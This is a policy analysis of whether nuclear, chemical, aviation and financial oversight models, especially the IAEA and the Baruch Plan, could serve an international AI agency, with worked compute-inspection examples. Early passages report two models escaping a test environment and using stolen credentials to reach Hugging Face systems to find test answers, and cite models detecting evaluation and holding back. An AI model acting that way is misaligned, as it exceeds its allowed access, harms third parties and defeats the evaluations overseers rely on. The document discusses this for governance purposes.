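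Private ownership of AI is less of an obstacle to international oversight than critics suggest. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two, but Belfield expects regulation of frontier AI to concern only five to ten companies. OPCW inspectors already visit private chemical plants, national authorities supervise private airlines and banks, and the Outer Space Treaty holds states responsible for what their companies do in space. Military projects are harder to oversee because governments keep them secret.

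AI also changes faster than anything the precedents regulate. A type of aircraft can stay in service for decades, and a significant quantity of plutonium is still 8 kg. PRCP notes that a significant quantity of compute would keep shrinking as algorithms improve. Slow rulemaking would make this problem worse.

### Agreement on the danger, and accidents people can see

States built the nuclear regime after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, concludes that states act together only once they agree that a danger is credible and can define it. He thought nobody had yet established how AI could destroy the world. In the same month, Afina and Lewis wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI.

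Loss of control is no longer only a hypothesis. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in 2026 and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. The incident doesn't show that AI could end civilization, but Belfield expects evaluations of new models to supply more evidence.

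Rival governments can still reach agreements. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, notes that the IAEA was founded during a tense phase of the Cold War. But commercial and strategic interests may prevent states from cooperating even when they see the danger. Chatham House (2026) considers coordination nearly impossible under the present political economy of AI and advises governments to prepare now for action after a crisis.

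An AI accident may be hard to recognize when it starts. A plane crash leaves wreckage and casualties, and in 1986 workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed and contained an intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. A rule requiring developers to report accidents would have produced no report during those days, because OpenAI did not yet know it was involved, so an international agency would also need reports from victims.

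### What an inspector has to understand

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the IAEA's accountability depends on inspectors being able to count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the people they inspect. But judging what an AI model can do requires expertise close to the developer's, and perhaps close to the model's own. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that frontier models can complete cybersecurity tasks that normally require a professional with more than ten years of experience.

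The main difficulty is that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't prove that a model lacks it. If a model breaks into a test network, even an inspector without the skill to do so can see that it succeeded. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have held back. The same paper cites research in which models detected with up to 80 percent accuracy that they were being evaluated.

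To get around this, an agency can concentrate on facts that don't require judging the model, such as which chips ran a job and who had access to the weights. It can also require the developer to show that certain risks stay below a set level, an approach called "affirmative safety" that Hatz describes as a cornerstone of nuclear safety regulation. The agency's staff would still have to find the mistakes in the developer's argument. The inspectors proposed in AI Frontiers would use AI systems, possibly the developer's own, to search the developer's records. That would save a lot of reading, but an untrustworthy model should not help decide whether its developer has followed the rules.

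### What researchers have learned from the nuclear analogy

Critics still object to the comparison. In September 2026, Gibbons argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. Hatz's 2025 review examined how researchers use these analogies. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, then checked the reference lists of the works she found. She kept 43 works that drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory to give advice about AI, and sorted them into four subjects: the early development of a technology, security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

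Her main finding is that the analogy can be useful even when the things compared are not closely similar. Researchers borrow ideas such as deterrence to describe rivalry over AI, learn from nuclear failures, and cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to show that governments have considered similar ideas before. Many are doubtful about verification, but Baker thinks the difficulties could be reduced to a level nuclear inspectors have already handled if negotiators focus on chips and prepare the methods early. Most works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits, and several propose combining parts of different institutions.

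Hatz's selection of works probably favored a positive result, since it left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory. Nuclear history also happened only once, so nobody can tell which of its features were necessary. People designing an agency often want a template, which is the use of the analogy that requires close similarity.

### Where each precedent fits

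In this matrix, "yes" means AI has the property the precedent relied on, "partly" means it has an imperfect substitute, and "no" means it has neither. "Not needed" means the precedent worked without that property.

| Property | Nuclear | Chemical | Aviation | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something physical to check | Partly: data centers are visible, models are not | Partly: inspectors can visit sites but have no samples to take | Partly: states can register data centers but not every copy of a model | Not needed: banks keep records, as cloud companies do |
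| Scarce inputs | Partly: while chipmaking stays concentrated | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Difficulty of copying | No | No: a copied recipe still needs ingredients | No: someone must build each aircraft | Partly: money moves easily, but banks can freeze it |
| Agreement on the danger | No: AI has had no Hiroshima | No: the ban followed decades of use in war | Partly: everyone wants to prevent crashes | Partly: states can start with acts that are already crimes |
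| Ownership | Partly: states controlled the early programs | Yes: inspectors visit private plants | Yes: states oversee private airlines | Yes: states oversee private banks |
| Separating civilian from harmful use | No: AI has no equivalent of bomb-grade uranium | Partly: purpose is hard to see in a model | Yes: safety rules cover many uses | Partly: suspicious use may look ordinary |
| Slow technical change | No | No | No | Partly: the FATF has revised its standards for cryptocurrency |
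| Visible accidents | No | Partly: victims may notice first | No | Not needed: banks report suspicions |
| Inspectors who need less expertise than the inspected | Partly: for chips, not capabilities | Partly: for sites, not capabilities | Partly: regulators rely on manufacturers' engineers for some checks | Yes: reviewers examine laws and supervision |

The financial column looks best partly because the FATF reviews how governments supervise banks and does not have to find hidden weapons. An AI agency that only reviewed national regulators could follow the FATF model closely, but one that had to detect secret training runs would still need something like nuclear or chemical inspection.

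An agency could not contain models after their weights are public, because the weights are easy to copy. Testing is also too limited for an agency to certify models as harmless on test results alone. A body that only writes standards could start despite disagreement about the danger, but an agency with rights of entry could not, because the governments that host frontier developers would have to grant those rights. Inspection could also become impossible later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the frontier, but if it can, inspectors could no longer rely on finding a few enormous data centers.

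The other differences affect the agency's design. AI changes quickly, so the agency's staff need authority to revise technical limits without a new treaty. Companies own the models, so much of the work has to happen within countries first. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) regard governing AI domestically as harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. If the countries with frontier developers have no rules of their own, an agency modeled on ICAO or the FATF would have very little to review.

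## International ownership and the Baruch Plan

An international agency could own a dangerous activity instead of policing those who carry it out. MAGIC, the proposed monopoly on training above a compute threshold, applies this idea to AI. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed such an agency for nuclear energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, and the number of warheads rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

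### Why the American planners distrusted inspection

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare a position on atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a government power company. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three industrial executives. The State Department published the consultants' plan, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, in March.

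Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, write that they first tried to design an inspection system but concluded unanimously that inspection could not provide security if countries went on running their own plants. Mining uranium, enriching it and making plutonium are steps toward both electricity and bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what each operator intended. By one estimate, watching a single enrichment plant would take a staff of 300, who would have to check people as well as instruments.

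The consultants doubted that good scientists would work as inspectors. Inspectors who did no research would fall behind, and they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Inspection would also leave countries as rivals, and a government that suspected another of cheating would have a reason to cheat first.

International ownership would make violations much easier to recognize. If only the agency may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is illegal, and nobody has to prove what its owner meant to do with the ore.

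### What the authority would own, run and license

The proposed Atomic Development Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and reactors that make plutonium. It would also have the sole right to study atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of any new route to a bomb.

Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including running research reactors and some power plants. The authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, treated so that nobody could make a bomb from it without a difficult separation process. Barnard and colleagues thought that a country diverting the fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this kind of denaturing is not technically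 possible. The consultants did, however, expect the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and they gave the authority the job of reviewing it.

The authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries, with at most a token guard, as a precaution against its own collapse. If one country seized the plants on its soil, others would have similar plants on theirs.

The authority would still carry out some inspections. Its geologists would search for undeclared ore, and its engineers would visit licensed reactors. To enter a suspicious site elsewhere, it might have to convince an international court that it had good grounds.

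### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch's plan kept the proposed international authority but gave private industry a larger role, especially in mining and refining. His speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities.

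Baruch's main addition was punishment. The treaty would fix penalties for offenses such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a license. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

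Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was the wrong thing to fight over. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

### Disarmament first or control first

Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counter-proposal five days later. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. Two UN committees would organize scientific exchange and oversee compliance, and the Security Council veto would remain.

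This plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The Soviet Union, under Baruch's plan, would have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors while the United States still had bombs and could make more. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, took the Soviet objection seriously. He told Truman that Moscow's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the bargaining continued.

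The American and Soviet positions on inspection moved closer together. In July, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. By November, Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies.

On 30 December 1946, the commission adopted its report, including Baruch's ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement left. That was too hopeful. Gromyko was still asking that day for an early convention banning the bomb, while the majority wanted the ban as part of a wider treaty on control.

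The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. In 1948 Soviet diplomats offered to let prohibition and control begin at the same time, but they wanted control to cover every stage of production at once. The majority did not accept this. The talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies, think it failed for several reasons and that removing one of them would probably not have saved it. They rely mostly on research about the American side because historians have written less about Soviet decisions.

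There is strong evidence that Stalin would have refused any plan. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway notes that Stalin had launched a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Holloway doubts that the later Soviet offer of inspection shows Stalin wanted an agreement, because a reasonable-sounding alternative also helped deny the United States political gains from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but he added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either, so even Gromyko did not put the whole blame on Moscow.

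The American terms would have been hard for any Soviet leader to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in the order of steps, because the United States could learn where Soviet uranium was and then leave, having given up little. Baruch made this worse by insisting that the uranium survey come first, but the problem predated him. The consultants had already assured American readers that the United States would be in a favorable position if the plan collapsed at any point in the transition, and they set no date for the country to stop making bombs. Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for Congress, faults American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

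The exposure of a Soviet spy ring in early 1946 reduced trust, although historians disagree about how far it changed American policy. Secrecy probably mattered more than espionage. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use it, and officials who expected a long American monopoly had less reason to trade it away. A survey of Soviet mines and factories could have given the United States a target list at a time when some American generals favored a preventive attack. Any access broad enough to reassure American officials would therefore have frightened Soviet leaders, and more skillful diplomacy could not have changed that.

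The timing was also bad. In the months before Baruch's speech, Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech and the presence of Soviet troops in Iran caused a crisis. The United States was sending its soldiers home. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, it would not give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls while Soviet troops seemed to threaten Europe. An earlier start might have helped a little, but Stalin's bomb program began before most of these disputes. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required a much bigger change, such as military parity between the two countries or leaders far more worried about an arms race.

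### What an AI authority would have to own

Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea for emerging technologies in 2024, and admitted that states would have to give up a lot of sovereignty. The table restates the 1946 plan in terms of AI.

| The authority's role in 1946 | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Own uranium and thorium | Own advanced chips, or the factories that make them | Companies use the same chips for ordinary work |
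| Run enrichment plants and plutonium reactors | Run the largest data centers | Private companies own most of them |
| Own enriched uranium and plutonium | Hold the weights of frontier models | Nobody can prove that no other copy exists |
| Hold a monopoly on explosives research | Hold a monopoly on research into frontier training | Researchers can take ideas with them |
| License reactors that use denatured fuel | License smaller models and remote use of large ones | Small models become more capable |

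Barnard and colleagues wrote that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron instead of uranium. AI falls somewhere between these two cases, because an authority could take over the largest clusters but could not own every chip able to run a trained model.

A model with safeguards is AI's closest equivalent to denatured fuel. The authority could rent out access to its models but should not lease the weights, because users who hold a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards.

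International ownership would also be a bigger political step for AI than for nuclear technology in 1946. Governments controlled nuclear technology then, and it had little commercial use, whereas private companies develop most AI and the whole economy uses it. Governments would have to buy or expropriate some of the most valuable assets in the world. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds no political appetite even for an AI version of the IAEA, which owns no reactors. The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 did not mention an agency.

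### The order of steps between the United States and China

American developers are ahead, so they would have more to give up. But if the treaty began with a full count of chips and data centers, China would have to reveal secret sites and any smuggled chips, and the United States could use the information to tighten its export controls and then withdraw. The uranium survey in the Baruch Plan posed a similar risk for the Soviet Union.

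Suppose instead that American companies had to hand over their weights first. If China obtained a copy through the authority, it could leave the treaty and keep the model. The consultants of 1946 could tell Americans that their plants and bombs would stay on American soil during the transition. Weights offer no such reassurance, so they should probably come last:

1. Both countries declare their chips and large data centers on the same day, and each checks the other's list.
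2. Both stop training above an agreed limit.
3. The authority takes over a few data centers in each country, then more.
4. Developers give the authority custody of their frontier weights and delete all other copies.

Smaller steps reduce what either side loses if the other walks away, but they do not remove the problem. A freeze on training would preserve the American lead for as long as the later steps took. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan's failure that rivals will not see such an arrangement as fair. Nor can anyone fully verify the last step, because a hidden copy of a model can fit on a few storage drives.

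In one respect the problem is easier than in 1946. If the American lead is as short as Scher and colleagues estimate, the United States would lose less by giving it up. But treaty talks could easily outlast that lead, and a government that expected to be ahead by the end would have a reason to delay.

### The case for ownership and the case against

Inspection leaves rival developers in place, and each still gains by working as close to the limit as it can. If one authority did all the frontier training, it could spend another six months on safety tests without a competitor getting ahead. Its researchers would also understand the models as well as anyone, while outside inspectors might not. Any other large training run would be illegal, so nobody would have to judge how dangerous the resulting model was.

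The drawback of international ownership is that it would greatly concentrate power. Whoever controlled the authority would control the most capable AI in the world, and no other developer would be strong enough to compete with it or to notice that something was wrong. A government could capture the authority by seizing a data center, but also by placing loyal staff who quietly changed how a model behaved, which would be much harder to detect than troops around a uranium plant.

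The consultants' proposal to spread the plants among many countries would work badly for AI. Baruch thought that a country seizing a nuclear plant would need up to a year to make a bomb, and others could use that time to respond. A country that seized a data center holding a frontier model could start using the model the same day. If the authority kept only one copy of the model, a successful seizure would leave everyone else with nothing comparable. Keeping copies in several countries would give the others a fallback, but it would also give thieves more targets and leave every host with a frontier model if the authority collapsed.

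Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. The later history of nuclear control supports this up to a point. The consultants saw no hope of safety if countries ran dangerous plants themselves, yet the IAEA has inspected nationally owned plants with considerable success. However, its inspections did not stop the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which was the danger the consultants most wanted to remove. International ownership is therefore worth considering mainly as a response to a race between the leading AI powers, which would first have to trust a common authority with the technology they are competing over.

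## Inspection on the IAEA model

Unlike the authority proposed in 1946, the IAEA leaves nuclear plants to countries and companies, and its inspectors check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium to weapons.

### How safeguards work

A state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The process has five steps:

1. The state declares its nuclear sites and material. Plant operators record what arrives, what leaves and what remains, and a national authority sends the accounts to the IAEA.
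2. Inspectors compare each plant with its declared design, so that they know where material could leave unnoticed.
3. Inspectors check the accounts. They count and weigh items, take samples, and examine the cameras and seals that they left behind on earlier visits.
4. The secretariat combines the results with other evidence, such as satellite images, and draws a conclusion about each state every year.
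5. If a state has broken its agreement, the Board of Governors can demand that it comply and report it to the UN Security Council.

Most IAEA inspections are routine. NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit, explains that the agency can also call for a special inspection when it considers a state's information inadequate.

Accounts of nuclear material never balance exactly, because instruments have errors and some material sticks in pipes. Inspectors therefore look for losses of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235.

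A timeliness goal is the time within which inspectors should detect the loss of a significant quantity. It depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

This system works less well at very large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there have to rely on cameras and continuous monitoring as well as the accounts.

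The IAEA has only a few hundred inspectors and says it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. NEI Magazine reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. That is about 11 days for each of the roughly 1,300 sites, with fewer than 40 inspectors in the field on an average day. The system depends heavily on states keeping honest and competent records, with enough checking to make falsification risky.

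### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Until 1991, inspectors mostly checked the material that states had declared. Iraq passed these checks while it secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a research center that inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors uncovered the full program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to give them much wider access.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that states can choose to sign. A state that signs must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors gain "complementary access", which lets them look for undeclared activity. They can enter within 24 hours, and sometimes with two hours' notice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Only 183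 of the 3,011 verification activities in 2018 were complementary access visits.

These visits can detect nuclear material at sites a country has not declared. The IAEA reported that visits in 2019 and 2020 found man-made uranium particles at three such sites in Iran.

At the end of 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 137 of them also had the Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. Where a state has not accepted the protocol, the agency can draw that conclusion only about declared material. An AI agency limited to declared data centers would likewise be unable to draw conclusions about undeclared ones.

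### Access in return for inspection

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accept inspection as part of a bargain. The treaty recognizes their right to civilian nuclear technology, and its members may export nuclear material and specialized equipment to them only under safeguards. Five members keep their weapons and open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. The IAEA also helps its members with cancer treatment, farming and water management, which matters more than reactors to many poorer countries.

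The IAEA's statute directs it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure as far as it can that its help serves no military purpose. These tasks conflict because every new reactor adds material to inspect, and an agency that promotes nuclear power has a reason to play down its dangers. The United States once gave both tasks to its Atomic Energy Commission, but Congress split it in 1974, largely because of this conflict.

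The argument for combining inspection with benefits is that few states would join an organization that only policed them. An AI agency could reduce the conflict between the two roles by offering benefits that add little danger, such as training, computing time for medical research, or help with testing models. It should probably also keep the staff who provide benefits separate from the inspectors, so that nobody has to accuse a government while negotiating a project with it.

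### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The IAEA had corrected its earlier failure by early 2003, when its inspectors reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own searches later confirmed that the inspectors were right.

IAEA inspectors detected a false declaration by North Korea but had little power to act on it. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea then refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. The IAEA's Board of Governors reported it to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions.

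A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production in 1994. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT weeks later and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors returned for a limited mission between 2007 and 2009. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025*, the agency stays ready to return if North Korea asks.

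The Iranian case remains unresolved. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gave the Board a full assessment of Iran's undeclared material and cooperation with inspectors. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan the day the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They have never seen the plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is.

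Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites in 2025, but not to the bombed ones. A second war began in February 2026, and the agency stopped all its field work in Iran. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* that the work resumed in June with a visit to the Bushehr power plant, which was also the only place the agency inspected in the quarter before the Board's November meeting.

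The IAEA (2026) has been unable to verify 440 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium since June 2025. At 60 percent enrichment, that amount contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The timeliness goal for such material is one month, but by November 2026 inspectors had not seen it for 17 months.

Iran considers normal inspections "materially impracticable" while it is under attack, according to the Iranian state media report *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (PressTV, 2026). The IAEA (2025) had already rejected any suspension of the safeguards agreement, whatever the circumstances. Earlier Security Council resolutions against Iran came back into effect in 2025, as the United States' *U.S. Statement* (2025) noted, but they have not restored inspectors' access.

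IAEA inspectors detected wrongdoing in North Korea and Iran, and no country is known to have built a bomb from material that inspectors were still monitoring. But inspectors need the consent of the state they inspect, and a government or a war can end their access within days. Any penalty depends on the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency that sent its findings to the Council could not expect action against either of the leading AI powers.

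### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield adapts both the IAEA and the NPT to AI. His International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier developers, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from the technology. It would look at individual companies and computing clusters, whereas an agency modeled on ICAO would certify countries. A Secure Chips Agreement would pressure countries to join, because its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.

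Belfield argues that countries could not escape the agreement for long by stockpiling chips, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. The restrictions would also leave most of the chip trade unaffected, since he estimates that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips.

The agency would grow in stages. First, national AI safety institutes would test models together, and governments would turn the shared methods into standards. The agency would then check whether companies had kept their promises, and later try inspections. Meanwhile, a registry would record who owned each advanced chip. It could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible.

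Belfield wants inspectors to visit only the largest clusters, where they might check random racks for tampering with monitoring equipment. He worries that inspections could expose trade secrets, and notes that the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason. He also expects progress to be slow, since the IAEA took more than a decade to agree on its model for comprehensive inspections.

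The exchange of technology for inspection is the weak part of the design. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection in return for nuclear technology from countries that have it. For AI, the most important places to inspect are in the countries that already lead. A threat to withhold chips could influence the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, though Belfield thinks they might resent it. It would not give anyone leverage over the United States.

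Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. It could then assure the allies that none of them was cutting corners, but it could not inspect China, whose progress worries Washington most. An agency covering both the United States and China would need a different bargain, in which each accepts inspectors because the other does. The chip registry would be useful to either kind of agency.

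### One inspection of a data center

Suppose an agreement requires companies to declare every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors are checking a data center's activity over the past 90 days. The government has declared the owner, the building plan, the power supply and the serial numbers of 40,000 chips.

The agency first compares the declaration with the chipmakers' sales records, which show 40,600 chips delivered to the site, 600 more than the company declared. The company has receipts for returning 500 faulty chips. The agency asks the government to trace the other 100.

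The company also provides a log of its computing jobs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes such a log, with each job's chip-hours, type of work, user and model. 40,000 chips running around the clock for 90 days provide 86.4 million chip-hours. The log accounts for 74 million chip-hours of work and 3.8 million of repairs and idle time, which leaves 8.6 million unexplained.

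At the site, inspectors read the serial numbers of 300 randomly chosen chips. If 1 percent of the declared chips were missing, the sample would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. The inspectors find all 300, so the site probably has the chips it should have. They still need to know what those chips did during the missing hours.

If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. The missing hours could have trained a model with about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an eighth of the limit. The company explains that a client with a confidentiality agreement used 8 million of the missing hours, and the client's bills and the site's power records support this. The remaining hours account for less than 10²⁴ FLOP. The secretariat reports that it found no sign of an undeclared run above the limit at this site.

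If the company had refused to explain, the secretariat would have reported that it could not account for 10 percent of the site's computing. The council would then have had to decide whether to request another visit or treat the refusal as a violation. Eight sites with gaps of that size could hide a run of almost 10²⁶ FLOP, so the secretariat also has to add up the gaps for each company and country.

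Dean and Larsen think that robust auditing could keep the error in such accounts to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. At this site, 6 percent is about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. For a company with a million such chips, it would be 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost twice the limit. Large plutonium plants pose the same difficulty, because a small percentage of their plutonium can be a dangerous amount.

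If the company used the whole site for one undeclared run, the run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 72 days, so an inspector who came every 90 days might arrive after it had finished. The agency would need monthly visits or continuous readings from the site.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 90 days does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so a 10²⁶ FLOP run of that length needs about 32,000 chips. Better training methods reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute required falls about sixfold a year. The table applies this estimate.

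| Time | FLOP for the same capability | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Days if the 40,000-chip site does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 72 |
| One year later | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 12 |
| Two years later | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | 2 |

After two years, a developer could reproduce the capability in a small part of an ordinary commercial data center. At the 40,000-chip site, the run would take only a weekend, so monthly visits would be too infrequent to catch it.

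The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues put 179 models on a common scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability comes from extra compute, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. Their results ranged from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction each year. With no reduction, the threshold would never go out of date, while a fiftyfold reduction would cut the 32,000 chips to about 640 within a year.

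Newer evidence suggests that the problem already exists. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a rule set at that threshold would have missed them. Another Anthropic cofounder, Sam McCandlish, noted that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

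Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, this tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress, and a dangerous model trained efficiently could still fall below the threshold. A low threshold also covers many models that are no longer remarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

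Some ways of improving a model hardly add to its measured training compute. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that the first stage of training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also train models on the outputs of other models and devote substantial compute to later stages that teach reasoning. Current rules often leave out the compute behind these methods. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that users can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work for longer.

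### What could replace it

The council could lower the threshold every year. The rule would stay simple, but members would have to agree on how fast training methods were improving, and each would be tempted to favor the estimate that suited its own developers.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better methods lower the loss just as extra compute does, so such a limit would not become outdated the way a FLOP threshold does. Kaplan welcomes the idea but cautions that loss has drawbacks. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so a developer could make a model much more capable without changing its loss.

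Rules could instead apply to a developer as a whole. Any company with more than a set amount of compute would report every large use of that compute, including research and running AI agents, however small each training run was. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests publishing how the company divides its compute and how much of its research is done by AI. A company-wide rule would have covered the Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, because Anthropic is a large developer.

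The best replacement is probably to use company size to determine who reports and capability tests to determine which precautions a model needs. A FLOP threshold would still be useful as an early warning. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that crossing the threshold lead to notification and further testing, but not determine the safeguards by itself.

None of this would catch a small, unknown group that reproduced last year's frontier model on a few thousand chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous capabilities require.

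How feasible inspection is depends on what the agency's founders want from it. If they want to monitor the most advanced models, they can track the few companies with the most chips, at least while frontier models need large clusters. If they want to prevent anyone from developing a particular capability, inspectors must search for progressively smaller clusters each year, and eventually there will be too many to find.

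## Carrying out a treaty ban, as the OPCW and the CTBTO do

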